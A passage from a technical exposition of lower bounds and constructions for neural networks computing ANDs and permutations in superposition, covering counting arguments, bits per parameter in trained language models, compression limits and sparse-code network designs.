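This theorem is arguably more about routing outputs than about computing ANDs. The proof keeps the list of pairs fixed and varies only where their outputs go. If no two pairs share a feature, a network can pass all $m'$ tests without computing an AND, by copying the lower-numbered member of each pair to the right output and ignoring the other member. That network would fail the real task when only the lower-numbered member of a pair is active, but no test input covers this case.

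In their discussion of limitations, Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest lower bounds rely on ordered outputs and may overstate what is needed when the order does not matter. They also prove a bound for an unordered version of the task, in which an instance is a set of $m'$ pairs and the network only has to produce the right collection of output values, in any order.

The number of instances is now the number of ways to choose $m'$ pairs out of $N$, written $\binom{N}{m'}$. Bob can still identify the instance. He tries every pair of features in turn, and a pair is on the list exactly when one output is active. Without errors, almost all instances therefore need at least

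$$\log_2 \binom{N}{m'} \;\ge\; m' \log_2 \frac{N}{m'}$$

bits, apart from the usual small correction for strings of varying length. In the example with five features there are 10 possible pairs and 120 ways to choose three of them, so the minimum is 7 bits. The six orders of a given list account for only 3 bits. The full task, with both choices open, has 720 instances and needs 10 bits.

The growth of the unordered bound depends on how many of the possible pairs are on the list. If the list has about $m^{1.5}$ pairs, then $N/m'$ is about $\sqrt m/2$, and its logarithm is roughly half of $\log_2 m$. Whenever the list is smaller than the number of possible pairs by a factor of some fixed positive power of $m$, the bound is $\Omega(m' \log m)$. This is the same growth as in the ordered bound, because $m'$ is less than $m^2$, so $\log m$ is more than half of $\log m'$. If the list contains a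 fixed fraction of all pairs, such as half, then $N/m'$ is a constant and the bound is only $\Omega(m')$.

For a million ANDs, we can compute exactly how much each choice contributes to the minimum. A million pairs must involve at least 1,415 features and can involve at most two million. The table gives the two contributions in millions of bits.

| Features | Possible pairs | Choosing the pairs | Ordering the outputs | Share due to ordering |
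|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,415 | 1.0004 million | 0.005 | 18.5 | almost 100% |
| 2,001 | 2.001 million | 2.0 | 18.5 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 7.1 | 18.5 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 13.7 | 18.5 | 57% |
| 2 million | 2 trillion | 22.4 | 18.5 | 45% |

Simple descriptions come close to these figures. With 2,001 features, using one bit per possible pair to mark whether it is on the list takes 2,001,000 bits, only about a dozen more than the minimum for choosing the pairs. With two million features, listing the pairs at 41 bits each takes 41 million bits. Such a list also records the pairs' order, and the minimum for choosing and ordering them is 40.9 million bits.

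The objection is strong for dense lists and fairly weak for sparse ones. When the list contains half of all possible pairs, nine tenths of the bits only encode the order of the outputs. When each feature appears in about one pair, more than half of the bits remain after we drop the order.

### When the list contains every pair

At the far end of the table, the list contains all $N$ pairs. The unordered family then has only one member, so the bound is zero. The designer can build the whole computation into the fixed procedure $T$ and leave no parameters to set.

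The ordered theorem still applies to this case, since it allows $m' = N$, but the architecture must then be able to output all the ANDs in any prescribed order. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a paper about small networks that compute all pairwise ANDs, lists that task among those for which Adler and Shavit established bounds. That is right if the order of the outputs can vary. If the order is fixed or does not matter, counting instances gives no lower bound, although *The Ball and the Box* shows that a single layer reading a random code still needs a minimum width because of interference.

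### The unordered task is a memory test

The unordered bound measures what it takes to store a list of pairs, and it would hold even if the network never produced $m'$ separate features. When two features are active, at most one AND can be active, so the collection of output values contains either a single 1 or none. A network with one output could give the same information by indicating whether the active pair is on the list, and the same bound would apply to it.

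Suppose the network must output each listed AND separately, in a standard order such as dictionary order of the pairs. Each list then has exactly one correct arrangement of outputs, so the number of instances is again $\binom{N}{m'}$ and the minimum number of bits is unchanged.

The type of gate also makes no difference to the count. If the network had to compute ORs instead of ANDs, there would be just as many lists to distinguish, so the error-free minimum would be the same. (To identify the list, Bob would also have to try each feature alone.) Since every instance uses the same kind of gate, the gate can be part of $T$, and the parameters only have to specify the wiring, meaning which features go into which gate and where the results go. This insensitivity to the gate seems to be a limit of the counting method in general. Replacing the ordered bound with the unordered one does not remove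 it, because the choice of pairs is also wiring.

The bits that specify the order are still a real requirement. A later computation that uses the AND of "wheels" and "windows" must read it from the right output. As with permutations, if the network's own parameters don't determine which output that is, the parameters of a later layer must.

### Errors without order

If mistakes are allowed, the unordered bound becomes weaker. Adler and Shavit prove that $\Omega(m')$ bits are still necessary for any fixed error rate below 1/8, as long as the list contains at most half of all possible pairs. They need this limit on the list's length because the proof starts with a pool of $2m'$ pairs, from which each instance selects $m'$. Each pair in the pool has one test input, in which only the two members of that pair are active. The correct answer is a single active output if the pair is on the list and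 none if it is not.

An instance is now a string of $2m'$ yes-or-no answers, half of them yes. As before, the proof needs a large collection of instances that differ widely, and here that collection is an error-correcting code. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result on such codes, guarantees exponentially many strings, any two of which differ in at least $m'/2$ places. That is a quarter of the test inputs, so Bob can recover the list if the network is wrong on fewer than an eighth of them.

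The published version of this step counts all strings of length $2m'$, including those that select more or fewer than $m'$ pairs. It should count only the strings that select exactly $m'$ pairs, which lowers the result by about 11 bits for a million ANDs. The proof then gives a minimum of about 180,000 bits, compared with 2 million bits for the same lists without errors.

Much of this drop comes from the method of proof. The direct count used earlier for permutations also works here, and it gives a better bound than the published one. One parameter string is good enough only for lists on which its answers are wrong in at most $2\epsilon m'$ places. There are at most $2^{2m' H(\epsilon)}$ such lists, where

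$$H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon \log_2 \epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

is the binary entropy function, which rises from 0 at $\epsilon = 0$ to 1 at $\epsilon = 1/2$. There are nearly $2^{2m'}$ lists to cover, so the parameters need at least about

$$2m'\,\big(1 - H(\epsilon)\big)$$

bits. For a million ANDs, this is 1.06 million bits at an error rate of 10%, about 913,000 at 1/8 and about 377,000 at 1/4. The bound is linear in $m'$ for every fixed error rate below 1/2. It cannot go any further, because a network that always answers 0 is right on exactly half of these test inputs.

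A better proof cannot restore the missing logarithm, however. For a million pairs of two million features, the error-free minimum was 22.4 million bits. If the network can wrongly accept about 10% of the unlisted pairs, it can store the listed pairs in a Bloom filter, the compact record of a set described earlier. The filter never misses a listed pair and takes about 4.8 bits per listed pair regardless of the number of features, or about 4.8 million bits for the whole list. At any fixed error rate, $O(m')$ bits are therefore enough for the unordered task.

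Requiring a separate output for each listed pair doesn't strengthen the bound much if the network may choose which output each pair gets. A minimal perfect hash function, which assigns a known set of items to different positions with none left over, can make this choice and takes as little as 1.44 bits per pair to store. With a fixed error rate, Adler and Shavit's bound grows from $m'$ to $m' \log m'$ only because each AND must go in a position assigned in advance.

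## What the bit bound implies for neuron counts and trained models

The counting argument gives a minimum number of bits, $B$, for a network's parameter description. For a million outputs in prescribed positions, $B$ is about 18.5 million. To get from bits to neurons, Adler and Shavit need three further assumptions in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*:

- every layer multiplies its input by an $n \times n$ matrix of weights;
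- the number of layers, $L$, does not grow with the number of features;
- the number of bits per parameter, $b$, does not grow either.

They state that the matrices are square and the precision is constant. They only imply that the depth is constant, but Shi and colleagues list constant depth as a condition.

### From bits to neurons

Each layer has $n^2$ weights and $n$ biases. The biases hardly matter when $n$ is large, so the network has room for about $Lbn^2$ bits. This must be at least $B$, so

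$$n \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{B}{Lb}}.$$

If $L$ and $b$ are constants, $B = \Omega(m' \log m')$ gives a width of $\Omega(\sqrt{m' \log m'})$. The table shows the smallest widths at which a network can hold the bits for a million ordered outputs, counting biases.

| Layers | Bits per parameter | Minimum width | Neurons in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1,075 | 2,150 |
| 2 | 16 | 760 | 1,520 |
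| 2 | 32 | 537 | 1,074 |
| 100 | 8 | 152 | 15,200 |

Doubling the depth lowers the minimum width by a factor of about 1.4, as does doubling the precision. But the deeper network has more neurons in total. Weights only connect neighbouring layers, so each neuron has fewer connections when the layers are narrower.

The square root also makes the width less sensitive to changes in $B$. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the test inputs, the direct count from the permutation task lowers $B$ to 16.5 million bits, but the width at $L = 2$ and $b = 8$ only falls from 1,075 to 1,016. Allowing the outputs to appear in any order can reduce the width more. For a million ANDs of 2,001 features, the minimum is then 2 million bits, or 354 neurons.

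The bound on neurons depends heavily on the assumption that the weight matrices are square. If the first layer takes a million separate inputs instead of a packed vector, its matrix has a million weights per neuron, so three neurons with 8-bit weights can hold all 18.5 million bits. Three neurons could hardly do the task, but counting bits no longer rules it out. The construction by Vaintrob and colleagues takes its inputs separately, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that it uses fewer neurons than their lower bound. Other shapes change only the constant factor. For example, many language models expand a vector of $n$ coordinates to $4n$ neurons and then shrink it back. The two matrices have $8n^2$ weights instead of $2n^2$, which halves the minimum $n$.

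The minimum number of parameters also depends on the assumption of constant precision. Adler and Shavit prove that $\Omega(m' \log m')$ bits are needed, but their abstract states this as a minimum number of parameters. If the number of bits per parameter may grow like $\log m'$, the minimum falls to $\Omega(m')$ parameters and $\Omega(\sqrt{m'})$ neurons per layer.

### The gap between storing and computing

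Asymptotically, computing features needs exponentially more neurons than storing them, but in actual neuron counts the gap appears only at around a million features. The next table compares the random sign code for two active features with the computing bound for two layers of 8-bit weights.

| Features | Dimensions that suffice for storing | Minimum width for computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 589 | 86 |
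| $10^6$ | 884 | 1,075 |
| $10^8$ | 1,179 | 12,533 |
| $10^{10}$ | 1,474 | about 141,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1,768 | about 1.55 million |

Below roughly 700,000 features, the computing bound is smaller than the storing figure, so these numbers don't show that computing needs more width than storing. The two are similar at a million features, and at $10^{12}$ the computing bound is almost 900 times the storing figure. Each hundredfold increase in features adds about 295 dimensions to the storing figure but multiplies the computing bound by more than ten.

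The bound also limits the number of outputs at a given width. Two layers of width 4,096 with 8-bit parameters hold about 268 million bits, which is enough to specify the order of about 12 million outputs, or nearly 3,000 times the width. Doubling the width to 8,192 raises the limit to about 45 million outputs, slightly less than four times as many, because each output's position takes more bits to specify when there are more positions.

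In general, the bound says that $m' \log m'$ is at most a constant times $n^2$. If there are more outputs than neurons in a layer, $\log m'$ is larger than $\log n$, so

$$m' = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right).$$

This holds even if there are fewer. Adler and Shavit describe it as the first subexponential limit on the number of features a network can compute.

In a 2024 study that Adler and Shavit cite, Anthropic researchers identified about twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was likely orders of magnitude higher. For a billion ordered outputs, the bound requires a width of at least about 42,000 with two 8-bit layers, but only about 6,000 with a hundred. So the bound does not rule out a billion features in a large model, especially as nobody has shown that such a model's features form an ordered family of this kind.

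### Long weights need many layers

Depth and precision can reduce the width much further than the first table suggests. The clearest evidence comes from research on memorisation, in which a network must return the right label for each of $N$ given inputs, whatever the labels are. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, constructed a ReLU network for this that is only 12 neurons wide. It has $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ parameters, far fewer than one per input, and it works for any inputs that are not too close together. The network processes an input in three steps:

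1. It turns the input into a single number, spaced so that the numbers for any two inputs differ by at least 2.
2. It finds which of about $\sqrt{N \log N}$ groups of neighbouring numbers this one belongs to, and retrieves two long integers for that group. The binary digits of one integer list the inputs in the group, and those of the other list their labels.
3. It works through the first integer a few digits at a time, compares each entry with the input, and outputs the matching entry from the second integer.

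The weights store the long integers, so each weight may need about $\sqrt{N \log N}$ bits. The network also needs about $\sqrt{N \log N}$ layers, since each layer can extract only a few digits.

Testing the permutation task on single features is a memorisation problem. Suppose the number $i$ stands for feature $i$, and the network must return the number of its new position. By the theorem, 12 neurons per layer are enough for any number of features, if depth and precision may both grow like $\sqrt{m \log m}$. Their product then grows like $m \log m$, the same rate as $B$. So the inequality $Lbn^2 \ge B$ cannot be improved by more than a constant factor for these test inputs. (This code fails when several features are active, because features 1 and 2 would add up to feature 3.)

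Vardi and colleagues also proved, by a similar counting argument, that high-precision weights are necessary. A network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each can be described in $O(W(b + \log W))$ bits, where the logarithm covers the positions of the weights. A network that memorises $N$ labels with only $N^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters, for $\epsilon$ up to 1/2, therefore needs roughly $N^\epsilon$ bits per parameter. Precision beyond about $\sqrt N$ bits does not help a ReLU network, because it needs $\Omega(\sqrt N)$ parameters even with unlimited precision.

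Precision helps even less when the depth is fixed. Vardi and colleagues cite a known upper limit of $O(WL \log W)$ on the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, however precise the weights are. This leads to a neuron bound for permutations that does not depend on precision (an addition to the published results). Take any half of the $m$ features. An order can send any chosen subset of them to the first half of the positions and the rest to the second half. If we follow the network with a fixed test of which half the active output is in, the network can therefore label these $m/2$ inputs in every possible way. The fixed test has no adjustable weights and only affects the logarithm, so $WL \log m$ must be at least proportional to $m$. With $W \approx Ln^2$, this gives

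$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\log m}}\right).$$

At a fixed depth, unlimited precision can therefore weaken Adler and Shavit's bound for ReLU networks by at most a factor of about $\log m$. Cheng and colleagues avoid this limit only because they do not use the ReLU.

A similar square root appears in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019). The paper shows that a three-layer ReLU network can memorise most datasets of $N$ points with a number of hidden neurons proportional to $\sqrt N$, and proves that width of this order is necessary.

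Memorisation is an inefficient way to compute ANDs, though. A lookup table for every input with two active features among a million would need $5 \times 10^{11}$ entries. Adler and Shavit estimate that memorising all inputs with $v$ active features takes $\tilde O(m^{v/2})$ neurons and $\tilde O(m^v)$ bits. For $v = 2$, the network would need about as many neurons as features, even if it only had to compute a million ANDs. A list of ANDs is much easier to specify than a table of arbitrary answers, which is also why lower bounds for memorisation do not directly apply to computing ANDs.

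### Bits per parameter in trained language models

The theorem does not require a trained network to use all the bits its parameters occupy. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits language models do use by training small GPT-style models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text), drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by storing them. For each dataset, they calculated how many bits the model's predictions would save in encoding it. The number of bits saved rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

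The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 for models trained in 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. The 16-bit estimates ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 across sixteen models with one to eight layers and between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, and larger models did not store noticeably more per parameter. These results are good evidence for treating the number of usable bits per parameter as roughly constant.

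The value of the constant depends on the experiment. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. According to the summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), rounding the weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also found only 1 bit per parameter for facts the model had seen 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer models that had to learn one random label for each short input.

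Measured capacity can be low because of the training or the measure as well as the network. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best possible weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a finished model (in this case Qwen2.5-1.5B), and notes that the true capacity may be higher. On a smaller Qwen model, the measured capacity was zero for the largest dataset. Training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode a random sequence from 1,068 to about 840, but the measure only counts reductions below 704. In *Linger and Lose* (2026), which covers models trained at low precision, some runs collapsed, and their measured capacity then alternated between low and partial levels from one evaluation to the next.

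These measurements can't replace $b$ in the lower bound, because a proof has to account for every bit a parameter has, even if ordinary training would leave most of them unused. If training could use 3.6 bits per parameter, the minimum width for a million ordered outputs with two layers would be roughly 1,600. With 2 usable bits, it would be roughly 2,150. These estimates assume that a network can store the positions of its outputs as efficiently as random text or facts, which these experiments did not test.

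### Compression and parameter counts

Adler and Shavit see their result as a limit on compression and name three common methods. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, sparsification (or pruning) sets most weights to zero, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. All three reduce the number of bits that can distinguish one instance from another. The table applies the bound to two layers of width 4,096 with 8-bit parameters.

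| Change to the network | Bits available | Most ordered outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 268 million | 12.2 million |
| 4-bit parameters | 134 million | 6.3 million |
| a smaller network, half as wide | 67 million | 3.3 million |
| 90% of weights zero, in positions that may vary | 43 million | 2.2 million |
| 90% of weights zero, in fixed positions | 27 million | 1.4 million |

The last two rows differ because the choice of which weights to keep also carries information, almost 16 million bits for a pruned network of this size. Counting only the remaining weights would therefore set the limit too low.

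The bound restricts compression only if the network is close to its limit. If the network has to handle a million ordered outputs, it needs 18.5 million of its 268 million bits, so the bound would allow it to shrink by a factor of 14. Networks can also lose accuracy long before they reach this limit. The models with 4-bit weights had room for 4 bits per parameter and had stored only 2 before rounding, so a shortage of bits can't explain why they lost about two thirds of their capacity.

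Adler and Shavit also conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. This is supported by the fact that the number of bits per feature grows slowly with the number of features. At 8 bits per parameter, an ordered output needs at least 2.3 parameters when there are a million outputs and 3.6 when there are a billion. But the bound only gives a maximum number of features for a given number of parameters. Their construction, which needs $O(m' \log^2 m')$ parameters, shows that a well-designed network can come fairly close to this maximum. A trained network could have billions of parameters and compute far fewer features than the maximum.

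*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies similar reasoning in the opposite direction, estimating the parameter counts of language models of undisclosed size from how many facts they know. It uses the measured range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate size to stored facts, but no comparable measurement exists for computed features.

### One trained model

Shi and colleagues object to applying the bound directly to a trained model, because such a model computes one function rather than a whole family. They point out that a single specialised function may have a much smaller implementation, and that anyone applying the bound to distillation or pruning would first have to show that the model's task and parameters meet the theorem's assumptions.

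Adler and Shavit concede in their appendix that the theorem gives no minimum for any particular function, but their claims about compression are not always as careful. Their abstract describes a limit on compressing a model while preserving its expressibility, meaning the range of functions it can compute with different parameters, and this limit follows from the theorem. Their introduction describes a limit on compression "without sacrificing computational accuracy". That does not follow for one trained model, because a compressed model could lose the ability to learn most other tasks in the family and still do its own task perfectly.

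The theorem holds for almost all functions in the family, which partly justifies applying it to trained models. If engineers choose a smaller architecture before they know which function it must compute, and it has too few bits, it can reproduce only a tiny share of the family and would almost certainly fail on a function picked at random. But training data are highly regular, and nobody knows whether the connections between features in a trained model are nearly as irregular as a random order. If they are much more regular, the model could be one of the exceptions with a short description.

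Adler and Shavit anticipated the objection about single models. They answer that a language model architecture is designed to implement a vast family of functions, from which training picks one, and that the bound applies to what the architecture can express before training. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it concerns the choice of architecture and doesn't settle how far one can compress the trained model.

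To extend the bound to language models, Adler and Shavit suggest a family based on shuffled text, in which the same architecture is trained on different random rearrangements of a corpus of $r$ words. If any two sufficiently different shuffles led to models that disagree on a large enough fraction of inputs, the shuffles could replace the orders in the argument for the permutation task, and the parameters would need $\Omega(r \log r)$ bits. They do not attempt to prove this and suggest it as future work.

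One problem is that swapping two copies of the same word leaves the corpus unchanged. With a vocabulary of $V$ words, there are at most $V^r$ different orders, so counting them gives at most $r \log_2 V$ bits. For a fixed vocabulary, this grows like $r$, not $r \log r$.

The more serious problem is that the premise is false for language models trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 model whose 8 billion parameters take up about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Even if the choice of shuffle carried only one bit per token, a very low estimate, telling all the shuffles apart would take nearly 60 times as many bits as the model has. A huge number of very different shuffles must therefore produce exactly the same parameters. The premise might hold for a corpus small enough to fit in the model, but then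 the bound would add little to the fact that a model can't store more bits than its parameters contain.

Experiments with ordinary text also suggest that different corpora can lead to similar functions. When Morris and colleagues increased the amount of text beyond a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual samples and began to learn patterns that held for new text. Two models trained on different samples of the same kind of text would presumably learn many of the same patterns. If so, the number of possible corpora is a poor guide to the number of functions training can produce.

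## Networks that come within a logarithmic factor of the bound

The bit bound rules out networks too narrow to store a description of their task. It doesn't show that wider networks can do the task, so the true minimum width could be far higher. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit give an upper bound on this minimum by constructing ReLU networks that rearrange features, or compute any list of $m'$ ANDs, with $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons per layer. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and at most two inputs may be active (allowing more requires extra neurons).

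### A code with few neurons per feature

The networks store features much as a Bloom filter does, except that each feature owns a far smaller share of the neurons. Write the input as a list $y$ of $m$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each active feature. The compressor $C$ is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per feature. Each entry is 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and a 1 means that the feature owns the neuron. The stored vector is

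$$x = Cy,$$

so the activity of a neuron is the number of active features that own it.

Row $i$ of the decompressor $D$ recovers feature $i$ by averaging the activity of the neurons assigned to it. This average is at least 1 for an active feature, because all its neurons have activity of at least 1. It is 0 for an inactive feature unless that feature shares neurons with an active one. Adler and Shavit set $p$ to about $(\log m)/n$, so that each feature is assigned about $\log m$ neurons. Two features then share so few neurons that the average for an inactive feature is $O(1/\log m)$, and a threshold of 1/2 separates active from inactive features.

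For example, suppose each of a million features is assigned 28 of 170,000 neurons. Only about one pair of features in 220 shares any neuron, and most likely no pair shares more than four. If so, when two features are active, the readout for an inactive feature is at most 8/28. A much denser code could store the features in just 255 neurons, but the sparse code makes it possible to rearrange them.

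### Rearranging features without unpacking them

Let $P$ be the $m \times m$ matrix that puts the features in the prescribed order. Adler and Shavit's permutation network multiplies the stored vector by

$$T = CPD,$$

which unpacks the features, reorders them and packs them again. The designer multiplies the three matrices together in advance, and the product has only $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The network contains this product and nothing else, so the million separate readouts never exist as activities of neurons.

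The drawback is that the network cannot clean the readouts before it packs them again, because applying a ReLU to each of them would take $m$ neurons. The false readings of inactive features go straight into the output. If $\epsilon = DCy - y$ is the list of errors in the readouts, the result is

$$Tx = C(Py) + C(P\epsilon).$$

The first term is the correct output in packed form and the second is interference.

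The average size of the interference follows from three simple counts. Let $d = pn$ be the number of neurons that each feature owns. An inactive feature shares on average $2d^2/n$ neurons with two active ones, so its average false reading is $2d/n$. Each neuron belongs to about $md/n$ features and adds up their false readings, which gives

$$\frac{md}{n} \cdot \frac{2d}{n} = \frac{2md^2}{n^2}.$$

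Since $d$ is proportional to $\log m$, this is of order $m \log^2 m / n^2$, as Adler and Shavit state. It stays constant when $n$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt m \log m$, and a large enough constant factor in $n$ makes it as small as necessary. With a tenth of the neurons, it would be 100 times as large.

The same quantity equals $2mp^2$, so the code must be sparse. In the earlier storage example, each feature was assigned a third of the neurons. With a million features, that would put interference of about 222,000 on every neuron, against a signal of 1. To keep $2mp^2$ small, $p$ can be at most of order $1/\sqrt m$.

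The number of neurons per feature, $d$, can't be too small either. Interference comes in steps of $1/d$, and it must stay low in every neuron for every possible pair of active features, or about $nm^2/2$ cases. The chance that it is too high in any one case falls exponentially with $d$, so keeping it low in all of them takes a $d$ of order $\log m$. The width is $n = d/p$, so it gets a factor of $\sqrt m$ from the sparsity of the code and a factor of $\log m$ from $d$.

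Two ReLU steps then clean the result. For a neuron with activity $a$, they compute

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - \tfrac14), \qquad 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2s).$$

Anything up to 1/4 becomes 0, and anything from 3/4 upwards becomes 1. Values between 1/4 and 3/4 become values between 0 and 1 (0.4 becomes 0.3, for example), although Adler and Shavit describe this as a threshold at 1/2. The output is therefore exact only if the interference never exceeds 1/4, and the width has to be large enough to ensure this.

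### The output needs its own code

The formula $CPD$ uses the same code before and after the rearrangement, and this fails for some orders. Suppose the order leaves half of the features in place and moves the rest, and one of the moved features is active. Each neuron assigned to that feature in its old position is also assigned to about $mp/2$ unmoved features. These features each have a small false reading because they share the neuron with the active feature, and those readings feed back into the same neuron. Each contributes $1/d$, so together they add $m/(2n)$. For a million features and 170,000 neurons, this is about 3, on a neuron that should mostly be at 0. Widening the network helps only if $n$ approaches or exceeds $m$, and then there is no superposition left.

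Drawing a fresh compressor $C'$ for the output and using $C'PD$ fixes this. Adler and Shavit already do so in their networks for ANDs. Ownership of a neuron in the old code is then independent of ownership in the new one, so the estimate of the interference holds.

Even so, no single $C'$ works for every order, because some order will always send many features that overlap with feature 1 to positions that all share one neuron. The designer therefore has to draw $C'$ after the order is known, test it, and draw again if it fails. This comes close to breaking the rule that the readout must not depend on the instance.

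A short list of codes avoids the problem. This argument and the repair are not in the published proof. Suppose a random $C'$ works for any given order with probability at least 1/2. There are about $2^{18.5 \text{ million}}$ orders, so a list of 19 million random codes almost certainly contains a working code for each order. Specifying which code to use takes 25 bits, which is negligible next to 18.5 million. A second matrix of the same kind can translate the chosen code into a standard one, so the final readout is the same for all orders.

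### ANDs of inputs used once

To compute an AND, the network has to send both inputs to the same neurons. In the simplest case, each input belongs to at most one AND. Adler and Shavit draw a random code for each output and give both of its inputs that code. They call the neurons in this code an output channel. With a bias of −1 and a ReLU, every neuron in the channel computes the AND of the two inputs. Each channel has many neurons and shares them with other channels.

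In this example, the output "1 AND 2" uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the output "3 AND 4" uses neurons 3, 4 and 5, so they share neuron 3. The table leaves out errors from unpacking the input.

| Active features | Neurons at 1 after the ReLU | Average for "1 AND 2" | Average for "3 AND 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1/3 | 1 |

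When features 1 and 3 are active, neuron 3 is at 1 although neither AND is true. No threshold can remove this error, because the neuron has the same activity as in a true AND. But a true AND switches on its whole channel, whereas an accidental meeting switches on only one or a few neurons. The network therefore averages over each channel, which leaves true ANDs at 1 and shrinks the false ones, and then packs the results into a fresh code. The complete computation is

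$$x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C_1' D_1\, \mathrm{ReLU}(C_0 D_0 x_0 + b)\big).$$

Here $D_0$ unpacks the stored inputs $x_0$, $C_0$ sends both inputs of each pair to that pair's channel, and $b$ subtracts 1 from every neuron. $D_1$ takes the averages and $C_1'$ packs the outputs. The network again contains only the two $n \times n$ products $C_0D_0$ and $C_1'D_1$. Adler and Shavit found that unpacking and packing a second time keeps the interference under control, though it might be expected to add more.

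This formula is not quite enough, because unpacking errors can bring a neuron's total slightly above 1 when only one input is active, and the excess remains after the network subtracts 1. The clean-up steps from the permutation network remove it, adding a constant number of layers.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) examined the signs of the weights in small networks trained by gradient descent and found output channels.

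### What goes wrong when inputs are reused

An input that belongs to several ANDs has to reach several channels. In $C_0$ it is therefore assigned every neuron in any of those channels, so two active inputs that have no AND in common will share a neuron by chance much more often.

Ignoring constant factors, a million ANDs get about 20,000 neurons, and each output owns 20 of them. An input with influence $t$ owns about $20t$ neurons, so two such inputs meet by accident on about

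$$\frac{(20t)^2}{20{,}000} = \frac{t^2}{50}$$

neurons. At influence 1 this hardly ever happens. At influence 10 there are about two accidental neurons, at 32 about 20, and at 100 about 200. A true AND switches on 20 neurons, so at an influence of about 32 the accidents become as numerous as the signal. In general, two inputs of influence $t$ meet by accident on about $t^2 \log^2 m'/n$ neurons. With $n$ at $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$, this equals the size of a channel, $\log m'$, when

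$$t = m'^{1/4}.$$

Up to that point the averaging still works. Each accidental neuron belongs to about 1,000 of the million channels and raises each of their averages by 1/20. Twenty such neurons add 1,000 to the sum of the averages, spread thinly over many outputs. When the network packs the outputs again, each neuron receives about a thousandth of that 1,000, so the error per neuron is about 1. Increasing the number of neurons by a constant factor brings this below 1/4. But if both inputs had influence 100, there would be ten times as many accidental neurons, and that factor would have to grow with $m'$.

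Adler and Shavit call an input light if it appears in at most $m'^{1/4}$ outputs and heavy if it appears in more. They divide the outputs into those with two light inputs, those with two heavy inputs, and those with one of each, and compute each group on separate neurons. Each group gets $O(\sqrt{m'} \log m')$ neurons, however few outputs it contains. Since the number of groups is constant, the total is also within this bound. The packing step before the computation sends each input to every group in which it appears.

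### Two heavy inputs

When both inputs to an AND are heavy, the network attaches codes to the inputs instead of the outputs, and Adler and Shavit call these input channels. Each heavy input's code includes each neuron with probability $m'^{-1/4}$, regardless of which ANDs the input appears in. For a million ANDs that is about one neuron in 32, or 632 of the 20,000. Any two heavy inputs share about 20 neurons, and their AND uses exactly those. An input can appear in any number of ANDs without needing more neurons, because its code overlaps with each partner's code in a different set of neurons. Vaintrob and colleagues had used the same idea to compute the AND of every pair of inputs.

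This works only because there are few heavy inputs. Each AND has two inputs and each heavy input appears in more than $m'^{1/4}$ ANDs, so there are fewer than $2m'^{3/4}$ heavy inputs, or about 63,000 for a million ANDs. Each neuron is then in the codes of at most about 2,000 heavy inputs. If a million light inputs had codes this large, each neuron would be in about 32,000 codes and would collect the unpacking errors from all of them. Input channels therefore produce too much interference when there are many inputs, while output channels do so when each input is used in many ANDs.

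Input channels can also handle the entire list, without any division into groups, if the average influence over all inputs exceeds $m'^{1/4}$. In the difficult lists, most inputs appear in few ANDs but a handful appear in very many.

### One heavy and one light input

Mixed outputs need a combination of the two methods. The heavy input keeps its random code, and the light input's code contains only neurons from the codes of its heavy partners, each chosen with probability $m'^{-1/4}$. In the example, the light input shares about 20 neurons with each partner.

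The method fails if one heavy input has too many light partners. In the extreme case, a single heavy input has an AND with every light input. All the light inputs must then share its 632 neurons, and each of these neurons belongs to tens of thousands of light inputs, so the unpacking errors are again too large. Adler and Shavit call inputs with an influence above $\sqrt{m'}$ super heavy and reverse the proportions for them. A super-heavy input gets a constant fraction of the neurons in its group, and its light partners get a small random selection.

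For a million ANDs, the four cases are as follows.

| Inputs of the AND | Influence | Which neurons compute it |
|---|---|---|
| two light | at most 31 each | a random code for this output, given to both inputs |
| two heavy | 32 or more each | the overlap of the two inputs' own random codes |
| light and heavy | heavy input between 32 and 1,000 | a random part of the heavy input's code |
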